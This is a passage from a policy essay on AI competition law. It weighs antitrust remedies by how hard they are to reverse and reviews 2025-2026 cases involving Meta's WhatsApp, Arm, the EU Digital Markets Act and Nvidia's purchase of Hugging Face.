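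The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, cited in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), argue that market power in AI does "a double harm", because it lowers the wages of workers whom AI displaces while raising the price of AI. The usual estimates of L leave out this added harm. Athey has also said that two or three good open models might be enough to restrain the companies that sell closed ones. Together, these points suggest that keeping good open models available is especially valuable.

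### Choosing tools by how easy they are to undo

An authority does not have to choose between doing nothing and breaking up a company. Its tools differ greatly in how much damage a mistake does and how long the damage lasts:

| Tool | Cost of using it by mistake | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff time and paperwork | Easy: the authority stops collecting data |
| Merger review | A useful deal fails, and a startup may lose its best buyer | Moderate: the firms can try again if the startup survives |
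| Interoperability and access duties | Engineering work, security risks and less reason to build the product | Moderate: the authority can lift the duty, but rivals may depend on it |
| Price or utility rules | Less investment, and officials choosing prices and products | Hard: firms and officials adapt to the rules |
| Break-up | Lost savings and years of disruption | Very hard: staff, systems and owners have separated |

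Monitoring is worth starting early for almost any value of p, since it costs little and gives the authority the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The authority could use a dashboard like Aoki's to follow several signs of competition. But monitoring helps only if the authority decides in advance what it will do when the signs get worse.

Merger review is unusual in that wrongly approving a deal can be harder to correct than wrongly blocking one. Once a buyer has merged the two companies' staff and software, an authority that changes its mind has to seek a break-up. The FTC sued Meta eight years after the Instagram purchase and lost the case five years later. In a fast-growing market, the review before a purchase may be the last chance to intervene easily.

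The dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp shows how a temporary access duty can work. In October 2025, Meta changed its business terms to bar companies whose main service was an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's business tools. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and Brazil's later issued a similar order. In June 2026, the European Commission told Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots at no charge until the Commission's investigation ended, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

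Meta objects that WhatsApp's business tools are meant for businesses to talk to their customers, and that supporting chatbots would take substantial resources. If the Commission eventually agrees, Meta will have devoted those resources to chatbots for the length of an investigation. ChatGPT could survive without WhatsApp, but ICLE mentions smaller assistants, such as Luzia and Zapia, that have no distribution network of their own. Some might run out of money before a final decision. A temporary order seems justified here because the harm from waiting could be permanent, while most of the harm from a mistaken order would end when the order did.

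Price rules are much riskier in a young market. Goldstein and Salib point out that utility regulation usually accepts a single firm and has the government supervise its prices and quality. This would be a poor fit for AI, because even leading experts disagree about which research will succeed, and many companies need to try different ideas. Prices also change too quickly for a fixed cap. By CCIA's figures, a cap set at the late-2022 price of a model as good as GPT-4 would have been about 50 times the market price by the end of 2025.

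Utility rules also tend to outlast the monopolies they were written for. Trucks began to take business from American railways in the 1920s, but Congress did not remove most federal controls on rail prices until 1980. A stable market for a basic service, such as a local water supply, is much better suited to price regulation. This is one reason a fixed market can justify stronger intervention than an equally concentrated growing one.

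A break-up is the hardest remedy to reverse, so an authority should normally need strong evidence that the monopoly will last and that milder remedies will fail. Growth can make a break-up less necessary by bringing in rivals, but it can also make a later break-up harder as the company combines its products. An authority could require a company to keep a newly bought business separate for a few years while the authority learns more, which would make the business easier to sell later.

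### AI investigations in late 2026

Authorities had already examined many AI partnerships by the end of 2025. In January 2024 the FTC ordered companies to provide information about their AI investments, and American officials later looked into Nvidia's sales practices and Google's deal with Character.AI. Barnett reports that inquiries into partnerships between platforms and developers ended early or may still have been open. He considers this level of attention to a young market almost unprecedented. But most of these inquiries were closer to monitoring than to the preventive punishment in his comparison.

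The current cases concern more specific conduct. According to Bologa, the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses basic processor designs to many chipmakers. The concern is that Arm now also competes in data-centre chips and could use its control of the designs against its customers. If a few designs are hard to replace, a chipmaker that cannot license them gains little from growth in chip sales.

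In Europe, much of the debate is about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on designated "gatekeeper" platforms without first requiring proof of harm in each case. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that the Commission has designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, signalled more investigations into AI and cloud computing in December, and raised the possibility of wider rules to help customers use competing clouds at once. Such rules would lower switching costs, which would matter most once growth slows and few new cloud customers remain.

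The DMA covers AI features inside a gatekeeper's designated services, but may not cover an independent chatbot, however large it becomes. ICLE objects to treating platforms and AI companies unequally in this way. In early 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features comparable to the access its own services have. CCIA's *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (2026) opposes using the DMA for generative AI and prefers ordinary competition law, which authorities apply after the conduct occurs.

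Ordinary cases are slow, however. CCIA's *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026) notes that ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google in 2020. CCIA cites this to show how fast markets change, but it also means an authority that waits for a market to tip may need another five years to get a remedy.

Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open models. The US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could close off that route to users, or tie developers to Nvidia's chips and CUDA software. European officials are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other chipmakers, and ten civil society organisations have asked for a full investigation. Because open models are an important limit on what closed developers can charge, a mistaken approval could affect much more than the chip market.

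Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of $150 million. The European Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. That threshold is based on current sales, but judging by the price, Nvidia seems to care much more about what Hugging Face could become. Nvidia has also challenged the Commission's review of its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup that was also below the threshold. An EU court is due to rule on that challenge in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to examine purchases of small, fast-growing companies before they go through.
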